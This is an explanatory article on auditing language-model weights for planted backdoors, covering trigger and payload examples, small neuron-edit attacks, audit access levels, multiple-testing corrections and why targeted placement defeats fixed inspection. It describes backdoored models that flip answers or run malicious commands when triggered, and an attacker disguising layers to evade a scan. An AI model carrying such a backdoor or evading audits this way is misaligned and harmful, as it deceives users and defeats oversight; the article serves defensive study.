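# Detecting backdoors in neural network weights and the effect of auditing many items at once

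## What a backdoor in a model's weights is and what an auditor can examine

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a trained neural network and that stays inactive until a particular input appears. Until then the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. An auditor who cannot guess the input can still look for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. What such an inspection can find is now a practical question, because people routinely download, alter and re-share open language models. It is also partly a statistical question, because a mid-sized language model has several hundred thousand separate parts to examine, and an error rate that looks negligible for one part can produce many false alarms across the whole model.

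### Weights, layers and neurons

In a February 2026 post announcing a backdoor scanner, Microsoft divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers called parameters, and the code that turns those numbers into output. During training, an optimisation program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning continues this process for a shorter time on a narrower set of examples. Because it starts from a trained model, most parameters change very little.

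A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward part. It computes a single number, its activation, from the vector and adds its own output vector, scaled by that activation, to the running total that the next layer receives. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) specifies a gated design in which each neuron has three lists of weights, two for its input and one for its output. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 weights, and the neurons together hold about 5.4 billion of the model's 8.19 billion parameters.

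### The "Quartz ledger:" model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a simple backdoor in a small open model fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training examples often suggest an answer of their own. One asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, and the model learns to reply Lima regardless. One example in eight is poisoned by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The finished model still replies Lima to the plain question, but it replies Quito when the phrase comes first.

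The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement it switches on is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts per model and treats a value near 1.00 as showing that the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for these models. The attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, because an owner would notice if the model got worse at its job. Khilar also trained in decoys, phrases that share wording with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so that a detection method could not succeed merely by detecting that some prefix was special.

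A trigger can also be a condition rather than a string, such as the topic of a prompt or a reference to events after the model's training data ends (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). The same paper's examples of payloads include a fixed reply, answers that drift towards a chosen topic, and compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse. If the model is an AI agent that can run programs on its user's machine, the payload may be a command. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, point out that a few tokens can fetch and run a script of any length, so a small payload can do a great deal of harm.

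### How backdoors get in, and why testing misses them

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) lists poisoned training data, malicious fine-tuning and direct changes to the stored parameters as the established ways to insert a backdoor. Direct changes can be very small. Zeng and colleagues rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line agents. They fitted the change on 23 recorded sessions, and the model then predicted the payload on at least 98.8 per cent of the triggered test sessions. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002 per cent) and made the model print a marker word when triggered. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. Tanveer does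 not infer from these few prompts that the two models behave alike everywhere.

All of this requires write access to the weights before the victim loads them. An insider at the developer has that access, and so does anyone who downloads a popular model, alters it and uploads the result under a similar name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) includes the second scenario in its threat model. A checksum offers little protection here because it shows only that a file matches an expected fingerprint. As Tanveer notes, a match establishes nothing about behaviour if the fingerprint arrived with the malicious file.

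Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" splits into four tokens, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length. The odds are somewhat better than this suggests, because Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work as well, and in some models even a single token of it does. But there is no particular reason to expect even a fragment of the trigger in a standard benchmark. Without the trigger, benchmark scores may give no reason to infer a backdoor. When Zeng and colleagues gave 88 terminal tasks to Qwen3.6-27B and to two backdoored versions of it, with one attempt per task, the unaltered model completed 41 and each altered version completed 37. On the problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, one altered version had the same first-attempt score as the unaltered model.

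### What an audit can score

An item is anything the audit scores separately, and the auditor can choose among several kinds. The counts below are for Qwen3-8B. They are based on the dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) and, for learned features, on *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Kind of item | How the count arises | Count |
|---|---|---|
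| Single parameters | every stored number | 8.19 billion |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 36 layers × 65,536 | 2,359,296 |
| Neurons | 36 layers × 12,288 | 442,368 |
| Singular directions, feed-forward matrices only | 36 layers × 3 matrices × 4,096 | 442,368 |
| Vocabulary tokens | one score per token | 151,936 |
| Attention heads | 36 layers × 32 | 1,152 |

A single parameter means little in isolation, so audits usually examine larger units. Neurons are a natural choice when the attacker may have edited them, but they are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes how individual neurons respond in unrelated contexts, possibly because a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions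 from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features each respond to a single recognisable thing. The model's file does not contain these features, so an auditor who uses them to examine weights measures how strongly the weights act along each feature's direction.

The number of features is therefore a design choice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms the figure of 65,536 per layer for Qwen3-8B, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists public collections for other models with about 16,000 to 256,000 features.

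An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in the attention part of a layer, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens draw information from which others. Singular directions come from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into pairs of input and output directions ordered by strength. An auditor may keep only the strongest few pairs per matrix. Vocabulary tokens are useful to examine because many triggers are made of them. For each token, the auditor measures how strongly the weights, or a change in the weights, respond to it.

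Most of these numbers are higher for larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives dimensions for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large that work out to 2.5 million neurons and 8,448 heads. An audit can also score combinations of two kinds of item. Khilar groups the matrices that take a token's vector as input into sites, with one attention site and one feed-forward site per layer, and scores all 49,152 tokens at up to ten sites. This produces up to 491,520 scores, and the method keeps the highest for each token.

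### Four levels of access

The suspect model is the one under audit. An auditor who has only the suspect must use the model itself as the reference, for example by checking whether one neuron's weights are unusually large compared with those of the other neurons in its layer. Zeng and colleagues gave their detectors only the suspect model, with no trusted copy, no trigger and no hint of where to look.

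Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model. An auditor who also has the original can subtract its weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume the auditor has only these two models, with no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. In Khilar's experiments, the weight difference from an ordinary fine-tune was only about 0.1 per cent of the size of the original weights. The auditor does have to trust the original and be sure that the suspect descends from it.

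After subtraction, most of what remains is the effect of legitimate training. An auditor can recognise it more easily with a few clean models, which are known to have no planted backdoor and are ideally other fine-tunes of the same original. Khilar uses five. Clean models help because two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78, so a token's high raw score comes more from the original model than from anything the suspect model learned.

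At the highest level of access, the auditor has a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models and can train a classifier on it. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, produced 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them backdoored. Only 194 of the models come from its rounds on large language models.

These levels describe the auditor's access during the audit, but a detector may have needed more during its development. One detector from Zeng and colleagues examines a suspect model without the original, but they first fitted it to 151 labelled models. Whether the auditor may run the suspect model is a separate question. Microsoft's scanner runs it, whereas Khilar's method runs only the original, because Khilar reasons that nobody should run a program they distrust to find out whether to trust it.

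### Scores and error rates

Most audits compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the probability that the audit flags something backdoored, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags something clean. Either rate can refer to items or to whole models, and the two are not interchangeable. Two of the measures that Zeng and colleagues tested score every neuron in a layer and use the most extreme value as the model's score, so any one of some 12,000 neurons can get the whole model flagged. Published rates are estimates, often from small samples. Zeng and colleagues' test set had 31 clean models, so one extra false alarm raises the measured false-alarm rate by more than three percentage points.

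The null distribution is the spread of scores that clean models or clean items produce. An item's standard score is its score minus the average clean score, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. For example, if a token averages 2.0 across clean fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores 4.0 in the suspect model, its standard score is (4.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 4. A p-value is the probability that a clean item would score at least as high as the item being tested. This differs from the probability that the item is clean, which also depends on how common backdoors are.

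AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. TrojAI adopted it after an earlier measure penalised detectors for poorly calibrated probabilities even when their yes-or-no verdicts were right. But a high AUC does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate at the threshold an auditor has to use.

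### Whether, where and what

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, where in the weights it sits, or what triggers it. A method can answer only one of these questions. For example, a classifier trained on labelled models may detect a backdoor without locating it. Khilar's method proposes a trigger token, but the attack success rate was still 0.97 after all the weights it had scanned were restored to their original values, so the payload did not depend on the weights that reveal the trigger.

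Of the three answers, a trigger is the easiest to check, since someone willing to run the model can type it in and see what happens. But a model may have more than one trigger, and TrojAI put as many as four into a single model. It can also be unclear whether a model has a backdoor at all. Reese and colleagues report that models often learn false shortcuts from their training data, and that an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. Weights don't record intent, so telling an accidental shortcut from a backdoor may require evidence about where the model came from and who handled it.

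## How false alarms and misses add up across many items

Even in a backdoored model, nearly all neurons are clean, so almost every neuron an audit scores is another chance for a false alarm. The auditor can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but a threshold high enough to exclude almost every clean neuron will also exclude many planted ones. A few short formulas give the size of both effects.

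Suppose an attacker has planted seven of the neurons in a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all. Seven is the number that Zeng and colleagues edited in Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The audit gives each neuron one standard score. Clean neurons' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and planted neurons' scores have the same spread but average 4. The average of 4 is an assumption for this example and does not come from a real backdoor.

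### False alarms among clean neurons

If N clean items each have a false-alarm rate of a, the expected number of false alarms is Na. For 442,368 neurons, seven of them planted, a rate of a = 0.001 gives about 442 expected false alarms. This holds whether or not the scores are independent, because expected values add either way.

The chance of at least one false alarm does depend on independence. One clean item stays below the threshold with probability 1 − a, and N independent items all stay below it with probability (1 − a)^N. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

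1 − (1 − a)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−Na) when a is small. At Na = 442, the chance that a clean model gets through without a single flag is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰. A rule that rejects any model with a flagged neuron would reject everything.

Counting the flags does not help much in telling a backdoored model from a clean one. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 corresponds to a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, which a planted neuron exceeds 82 per cent of the time, so the backdoored model produces on average about six true flags on top of the 442 false ones. But the number of false alarms varies between clean models with a standard deviation of about 21, so six extra flags are too few to stand out. Even if an auditor knew that the model had a backdoor, only about one flagged neuron in 78 would be a planted one.

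To hold the chance of any false alarm in a clean model to 5 per cent, the auditor sets the formula equal to 0.05 and solves for a, which gives exactly 1 − 0.95^(1/N), or about 1.16 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing 0.05 by N is easier to remember and gives a close, slightly stricter value of 1.13 × 10⁻⁷. Under a normal distribution, this corresponds to a threshold of about 5.18 standard deviations.

The threshold grows slowly with the number of items because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. An audit of one layer's 12,288 neurons needs a threshold of 4.46. An audit of all 8.19 billion parameters has more than 600,000 times as many items, yet its threshold is only about 6.8. These figures assume that clean scores stay normal that far from the average and that the auditor knows their true spread. Neither assumption is safe in a real audit.

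The formula can also convert a false-alarm rate per model into a rate per neuron. Two of the measures from Zeng and colleagues keep only the most extreme neuron's score. Used alone, one flagged 14 (45 per cent) of the 31 clean test models and the other flagged 10 (32 per cent). If each layer had 12,288 independent neurons, a false-alarm rate of only about one in 20,000 per neuron would produce the first result, and about one in 32,000 would produce the second.

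That calculation is only a rough guide, because Zeng and colleagues set the cut-offs by fitting a classifier to a collection in which about half the models were edited, and did not aim for any particular false-alarm rate. They also tried three measures that look only at the neuron with the largest output weights, and these did better, flagging between 10 and 16 per cent of the clean models. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from examining one neuron instead of thousands, because picking that neuron already involves a search through the layer, and the three measures look at different properties.

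A model-level rate also depends on which results the auditor counts as flags. Tanveer tested a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, using 22 models from its development. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". If the auditor counts both labels as flags, the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent. Counting only "backdoored" gives no false alarms among the 17 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

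### Misses among planted neurons

Let d be the detection rate per planted item and k the number of planted items. Each escapes with probability 1 − d. If they escape independently, all k do so with probability (1 − d)^k, and the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^k

Assuming independence is harder to justify here than it was for clean neurons, because the attacker chose all seven neurons for one purpose and they may all escape detection for the same reason.

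At the 5.18 threshold, the audit flags a planted neuron whose score averages 4 only if the score is at least 1.18 standard deviations above that average, which happens 12 per cent of the time. With seven such neurons, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.88⁷, or 59 per cent. The audit therefore misses this backdoor about two times in five, though it almost never flags a clean model.

Flagging one neuron may be enough to reject the model, but repairing it requires flagging all seven. The chance of that is 0.12⁷, less than one in a million.

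In the attack that Zeng and colleagues describe, a payload of P tokens needs roughly P planted neurons, so a longer payload gives the auditor more neurons to find. With the same shift and threshold, the chance of catching at least one is 12 per cent if there is one planted neuron and 92 per cent if there are twenty. A larger shift also makes detection more likely. The audit would catch a single planted neuron 95 per cent of the time if that neuron's score averaged 6.8 instead of 4.

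### What a narrower search buys

Zeng and colleagues made their edits in the last layer, so an auditor worried about that attack might score only that layer. With 12,288 neurons to test, the permitted false-alarm rate per neuron rises to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the threshold falls by 0.7 standard deviations, to 4.46. The audit then catches a given planted neuron 32 per cent of the time, nearly three times the rate at the higher threshold, and at least one of seven 93 per cent of the time.

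Searching only the last layer leaves out the 430,080 neurons in the other 35 layers, along with every attention head. If the attacker used one of those layers, the audit can flag the model only by accident. A compromise is to divide the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, allotting half to the last layer and half to everything else. The table compares the three searches, each of which holds the chance of any false alarm in a clean model to about 5 per cent.

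| Search | Threshold | At least one of seven caught, all in the last layer | At least one of seven caught, all in other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one threshold | 5.18 | 59% | 59% |
| Last layer only | 4.46 | 93% | none, except by accident |
| Budget split in half | 4.61 in the last layer, 5.30 elsewhere | 89% | 51% |

The best search depends on how likely the auditor thinks it is that the attacker used the last layer. Searching the last layer alone beats searching the whole model with one threshold only if that probability is above about 63 per cent. The split budget beats both when the probability is between about 21 and 92 per cent. It gives up four percentage points in the last layer but keeps most of the coverage elsewhere, which looks like a good trade unless the auditor has very specific information. An attacker who learns where auditors look can plant the neurons somewhere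 else.

The auditor has to choose the layer before seeing any scores. An auditor who scores all 36 layers, picks the one with the most extreme neuron and applies the 4.46 threshold to it has in effect run 36 tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean model is then 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 per cent. Trying several scoring methods also adds tests. An auditor who tries three on every neuron in the model and reports the most striking result has run 1.3 million tests.

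Pooling neurons also reduces the number of tests, for example by adding up all the standard scores in a layer and testing the 36 totals. This lowers the threshold to 2.99 but weakens the signal by more. Seven planted neurons add 28 to a layer's total on average, while the total for a clean layer has a standard deviation of √12,288, or 111. The shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the audit catches it about 0.3 per cent of the time.

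Pooling works well when a change is spread across many neurons. If an attacker's training raised every score in the layer by 0.05, no single neuron would stand out, but the total would move by 5.5 standard deviations. An auditor who doesn't know whether the backdoor is concentrated or spread out has reason to run both tests and count both when setting the threshold.

### The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures

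Statisticians have standard procedures for this problem, which use a p-value for each item to decide which items to flag. Suppose an auditor has tested six neurons, A to F, and tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent. The table gives each neuron's p-value and the limit that each procedure compares it with. Without correction, the auditor would flag A to E, because their p-values are below 0.05.

| Neuron | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
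|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.046 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Flagged | | A | A, B | A, B, C, D |

Bonferroni's procedure divides the tolerated error by the number of tests and flags every p-value at or below the result. Here the limit is 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, so it flags only A. The procedure controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm on the list. It works because the chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and six chances of 0.05 / 6 add up to 0.05. This holds however the tests depend on each other, although the procedure may be stricter than necessary when they are correlated.

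Holm's procedure controls the same error as the Bonferroni correction and never flags fewer items. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Here the auditor flags A and B, whose threshold is 0.0100, and stops at C, whose p-value exceeds 0.0125.

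The loosening limits don't raise the chance of a false alarm above 5 per cent. If m of the six neurons are clean, at most 6 − m correct flags can come before the first false alarm, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05 / m. The chance that any of the m clean neurons has a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05 / m, or 5 per cent.

On a short list, Holm's procedure can detect more than the Bonferroni correction while keeping the same bound on the chance of any false alarm. For 442,368 neurons it makes almost no difference, since flagging all seven planted neurons would only loosen the p-value limit from 0.05 / 442,368 to 0.05 / 442,361.

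The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average proportion of flagged items that are false alarms (counted as zero when nothing is flagged). The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, gives the one at rank j the limit j × 0.05 / 6, and flags every item up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. That rank is 4, because D's p-value of 0.031 is within its limit of 0.0333, while E and F are over theirs. The procedure therefore flags A to D, including C, even though C's p-value of 0.026 is slightly over its own limit of 0.025. Holm's procedure, by contrast, stops at the first p-value over its limit. The usual proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate assumes independent tests.

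An auditor who intends to accuse a publisher or delete the flagged neurons has reason to control the family-wise error rate, because even one false alarm would be a serious mistake. If flagging only decides which neurons an analyst examines next, the false discovery rate is the more natural choice, because the analyst can accept wasting one examination in twenty to miss fewer backdoor neurons.

For the verdict on a whole model, the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are more similar than they seem. In a clean model every flag is false, so the proportion of false flags is one if anything is flagged and zero otherwise. A false discovery rate of 5 per cent therefore means a 5 per cent chance of flagging anything in a clean model.

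Benjamini-Hochberg does not make the search for seven neurons reliable either. If it flagged seven of the 442,368, its p-value limit would be 7 × 0.05 / 442,368, which lowers the threshold from 5.18 to 4.80. At 4.80 the audit would catch each planted neuron only 21 per cent of the time, so it would rarely flag enough of them to reach that limit. The procedure helps most when a substantial share of the items are abnormal, and a backdoor of a few neurons is a tiny share.

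### Corrections in published work

Interpretability researchers already use these corrections, though usually on shorter lists. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) asked whether groups of neurons in image classifiers specialise in sub-tasks. They grouped neurons by how strongly their weights connected them or how closely their activations correlated. To measure a group's importance, they switched it off and recorded the drop in accuracy, then did the same with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

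Comparing a group with 19 random groups can't give a p-value below about 0.05, so no single group could have survived a strict correction for multiple tests. Hod and colleagues instead combined the results for all the groups in a network into one p-value. This pooling suits their question, which was about the network as a whole.

Hod and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across architectures, grouping methods and measures. Of their 80 p-values, 40 passed, which put the cut-off at 40 × 0.05 / 80 = 0.025. A result with p = 0.045 did not pass, though it would have counted as significant on its own. By the published figures, Bonferroni's limit of 0.000625 would have kept 33 of the 40. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore kept seven more results, but with it perhaps two of the 40 are false. Hod and colleagues state that the procedure relies on the experiments being independent. Their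 independence is debatable here, because many of the 80 tests use the same networks.

In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) used the Bonferroni correction in backdoor detection itself. Their method records the activations of many image classifiers, extracts shared components from them, and tests whether a suspect model correlates with models known to have backdoors. It flags the suspect model if even one correlation is significant. In one set of 38 models, one version of the method missed 3 of the 22 backdoored models and flagged 3 of the 16 clean ones.

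Three false alarms in 16 is more than a working 5 per cent correction should normally allow. A likely explanation is that the p-values measure how surprising a correlation would be between unrelated models, but two models trained for the same task may correlate without either having a backdoor. Bonferroni's correction adjusts for the number of tests, but not for a wrong assumption about what clean models look like.

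### Clearing a model by checking every feature

Some interpretability researchers have suggested that an auditor could list everything a model can represent, check each entry, and declare the model safe if none is dangerous, instead of searching for something suspicious. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this enumerative safety and describes an "ambitious dream" of a complete list of features that would explain the model's computations and so guarantee that the model will not, for example, deceive its users.

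Such a guarantee is attractive because it would cover untested inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compares the list of features to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of formal logic. Someone with that list could begin to argue that the model contains no mechanism of a certain kind, and might catch problems nobody had thought to look for. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) points out that machine learning normally concerns average performance, whereas a claim such as "this model will never lie" is about every case. He calls the enumeration idea vague and highly speculative.

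If a backdoor depends on one feature, the audit finds it with probability c(1 − m), where c is the chance that the feature is on the list and m is the chance that the check misses it when it is listed. If the list is 95 per cent complete and the check misses one dangerous feature in ten, this probability is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. A perfect check would raise it only to 95 per cent, because no check can find a feature that is missing from the list.

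Completeness is the harder requirement. A list of neurons would be incomplete because models appear to hold more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the number of features is then no longer easy to know, and suggests that a large model might have a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. The size of a trained dictionary is a design choice, so going through every entry doesn't show that every feature has been covered.

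The list also has to cover unusual inputs, including secret triggers, which are extremely unusual. If a dictionary is trained on activations from ordinary text, a feature that responds only to the trigger may never have appeared in its training data.

A complete list of a model's features may not exist. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to enumerate every feature and check whether it is safe relies on a strong assumption, roughly that a model's computation consists entirely of separate features. According to the essay, weaker versions of this assumption are probably true, but the strong version is probably not. Models could contain many real, useful features and still do some of their computation in ways that no list of features captures. An incomplete list could still be useful for research, but it could not guarantee safety, because no one would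 know how much it missed.

The miss rate is also largely unmeasured. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a method for finding features involved in a model's refusal of harmful requests. Follow-up experiments confirmed a causal role for 47 of 50 candidates in the small model Gemma-2-2B and 42 of 50 in Qwen3-8B. These are good results, but they only measure how many of the flagged features were real. Enumerative safety requires knowing how many real features the method missed. In Gemma-2-2B, the filter kept 107 of 2,301 active features, and a feature that activates only on an unknown trigger might not be among those 2,301.

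The Qwen3-8B dictionary has 2,359,296 features, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per feature would leave the auditor with about 2,400 false alarms to examine. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5 per cent would need a threshold of 5.5 standard deviations, which would catch a feature shifted by 4 standard deviations only 7 per cent of the time. To clear a model, the auditor therefore has to accept the long list of false alarms and find a reliable way to examine each one.

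Olah suggests that an auditor might shorten the work by checking a family of features at a time, since features often form families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. This seems more promising for understanding a model's ordinary features than for ruling out backdoors, because a planted feature need not resemble anything around it.

It is also unclear what should make a feature fail the check. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, unsafe code and dangerous or criminal information, and finds that they influence what the model writes. It also cautions that the existence of these features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model presumably needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel, for example. Whether a feature is dangerous depends on when it becomes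 active and how other parts of the model use it, which an auditor cannot determine from a list of features.

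## Why a backdoor does not behave like a random fault

Reliability engineers use formulas like 1 − (1 − d)^k to work out how many parts of a machine to inspect and how many backups to fit. The simplest versions assume that faults occur independently of where an inspector will look, that they show up at some rate in ordinary use, and that one fault doesn't make another more likely. These assumptions are often reasonable for worn bearings but poor for a backdoor, because the attacker chooses its location, its trigger and what its parts have in common.

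### Placement and random inspection

A memory error flips a random bit in a model's weights, whereas an attacker can search for the few bits whose change would do the most damage. The attacker's ability to choose which bits to change also matters when an auditor can examine only part of a model.

Suppose an attacker has planted seven neurons among the 442,368 in Qwen3-8B. An auditor has a check that never misses a planted neuron, but it is so slow that the auditor can check only a tenth of the neurons. If the auditor picks that tenth at random, each planted neuron is left out with probability 0.9, so the sample contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent.

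Suppose the auditor always checks the same tenth of the neurons, say the first 44,237 in the file. If seven faults fell at random, at least one would still land in that tenth 52 per cent of the time. But an attacker who knows which neurons the auditor checks can put the backdoor in other neurons, so the auditor finds nothing.

Random selection restores the 52 per cent because a random tenth of the neurons has the same chance of including at least one of the attacker's seven, whichever seven the attacker picked. This holds only if the attacker fixed the weights before the draw and could not predict it. A public auditing script that always uses the same random seed selects the same neurons every time, so it offers no more protection than a fixed list.

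The auditor also has to draw neurons individually rather than by layer. Zeng and colleagues put all seven of their edited neurons in the last layer. An auditor who checks every neuron in four of the 36 layers, chosen at random, covers 11 per cent of the neurons. But that sample contains either all seven edited neurons or none, so the chance of finding the backdoor is only 11 per cent.

A small backdoor is hard to find even when the auditor draws neurons individually. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of seven planted neurons, the auditor must check 35 per cent of the model. If the attacker planted only one, the auditor must check 95 per cent.

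Khilar built an attack that shows how a fixed search can fail. The method normally reads every other layer among the first nine of SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model. Khilar trained the backdoor into the model while leaving the first 13 layers untouched, then disguised those layers by adding either random noise or the weight changes from a clean fine-tune. The method did not name a trigger token in any of the 16 disguised models. In the eight with noise, the attack success rate stayed at 1.00, so the disguise did not weaken the backdoor.

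Searching more layers does not easily solve the problem. When Khilar left the first 13 layers unchanged without disguising them, the method switched to the earliest changed layers and identified a trigger token in four of eight models. Scanning every layer from 14 to 20 instead succeeded in only two of eight, which Khilar attributes to misleadingly high scores from layer 20.

A real check also misses some of the planted neurons in the sample, and random selection can't correct for that. If the check has an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each planted neuron in the sample, the chance of finding at least one of seven falls from 52 to 30 per cent. If the attacker has designed the neurons to pass that check, the chance falls to zero however the auditor draws the sample.

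### Dormancy and failure-free testing

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

The 3/n rule can work well for ordinary faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which by the rule bounds its failure rate at 1.5 per cent. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million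 more random tests. The worst failed 9,656 of them, or 0.97 per cent, so all 27 stayed within the bound.

The bound held because the later tests resembled the earlier ones. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and a backdoored model behaves very differently on inputs with the trigger than on inputs without it. Zeng and colleagues ran their seven-neuron backdoor on 2,169 recorded sessions without the trigger and never saw the payload. By the 3/n rule, the payload rate on such sessions is below about 0.14 per cent. Yet the same model predicted the payload on nearly every session that contained the trigger. An owner who tested only sessions without the trigger would estimate the payload rate on those sessions accurately but would not learn how high it is when the trigger is present.

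Testing with random text does little better. If the trigger is two specific tokens in a row and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random pair has a 1 in 2.5 billion (50,000²) chance of matching it. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 adjacent pairs, so the trigger would appear in about one in 2.5 million prompts. A tester would need about 7.5 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

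A failure rate of one in 2.5 billion has little bearing on the risk from a backdoor, because the attacker may be able to supply the trigger, for example by putting it on a web page that an AI agent will read. The same rate might be low enough to ignore if the fault were random.

Some triggers are more common. For one set of experiments, Zeng and colleagues chose strings that already appeared in roughly half of the agent sessions they collected. Tests on similar tasks would soon expose such a backdoor. The two-token calculation also doesn't apply to the topic triggers that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, since a test set may happen to cover the topic.

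A trigger can also be rare during testing and become common afterwards. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that runs a malicious command when it sees the date 2027-01-01 in the terminal. Tests run in 2026 could easily never show that date, but any agent that printed the date on New Year's Day 2027 would see it. A tester can include future dates, but only after thinking of dates as a possible trigger.

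Engineers know that testing has limits when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free tests. More tests of realistic use still tighten a relevant bound on the failure rate of ordinary software, but they may never include the inputs that trigger a backdoor.

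### Dependence among the planted parts

In the seven-neuron example, the audit catches each planted neuron 12 per cent of the time. If each is caught or missed independently of the others, the audit catches at least one 59 per cent of the time. But if the audit looks for unusually large weights and the attacker has kept the weights of all seven in the normal range, it misses them all for the same reason. If the seven are always caught or missed together, the chance of catching at least one is 12 per cent, the same as for a single neuron.

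Engineers describe this with common-cause failure models, in which one event disables several parts at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such events can defeat the purpose of redundancy. The simplest version, the beta-factor model, attributes a share β of each part's failures to a cause that disables all the parts together and treats the rest as independent.

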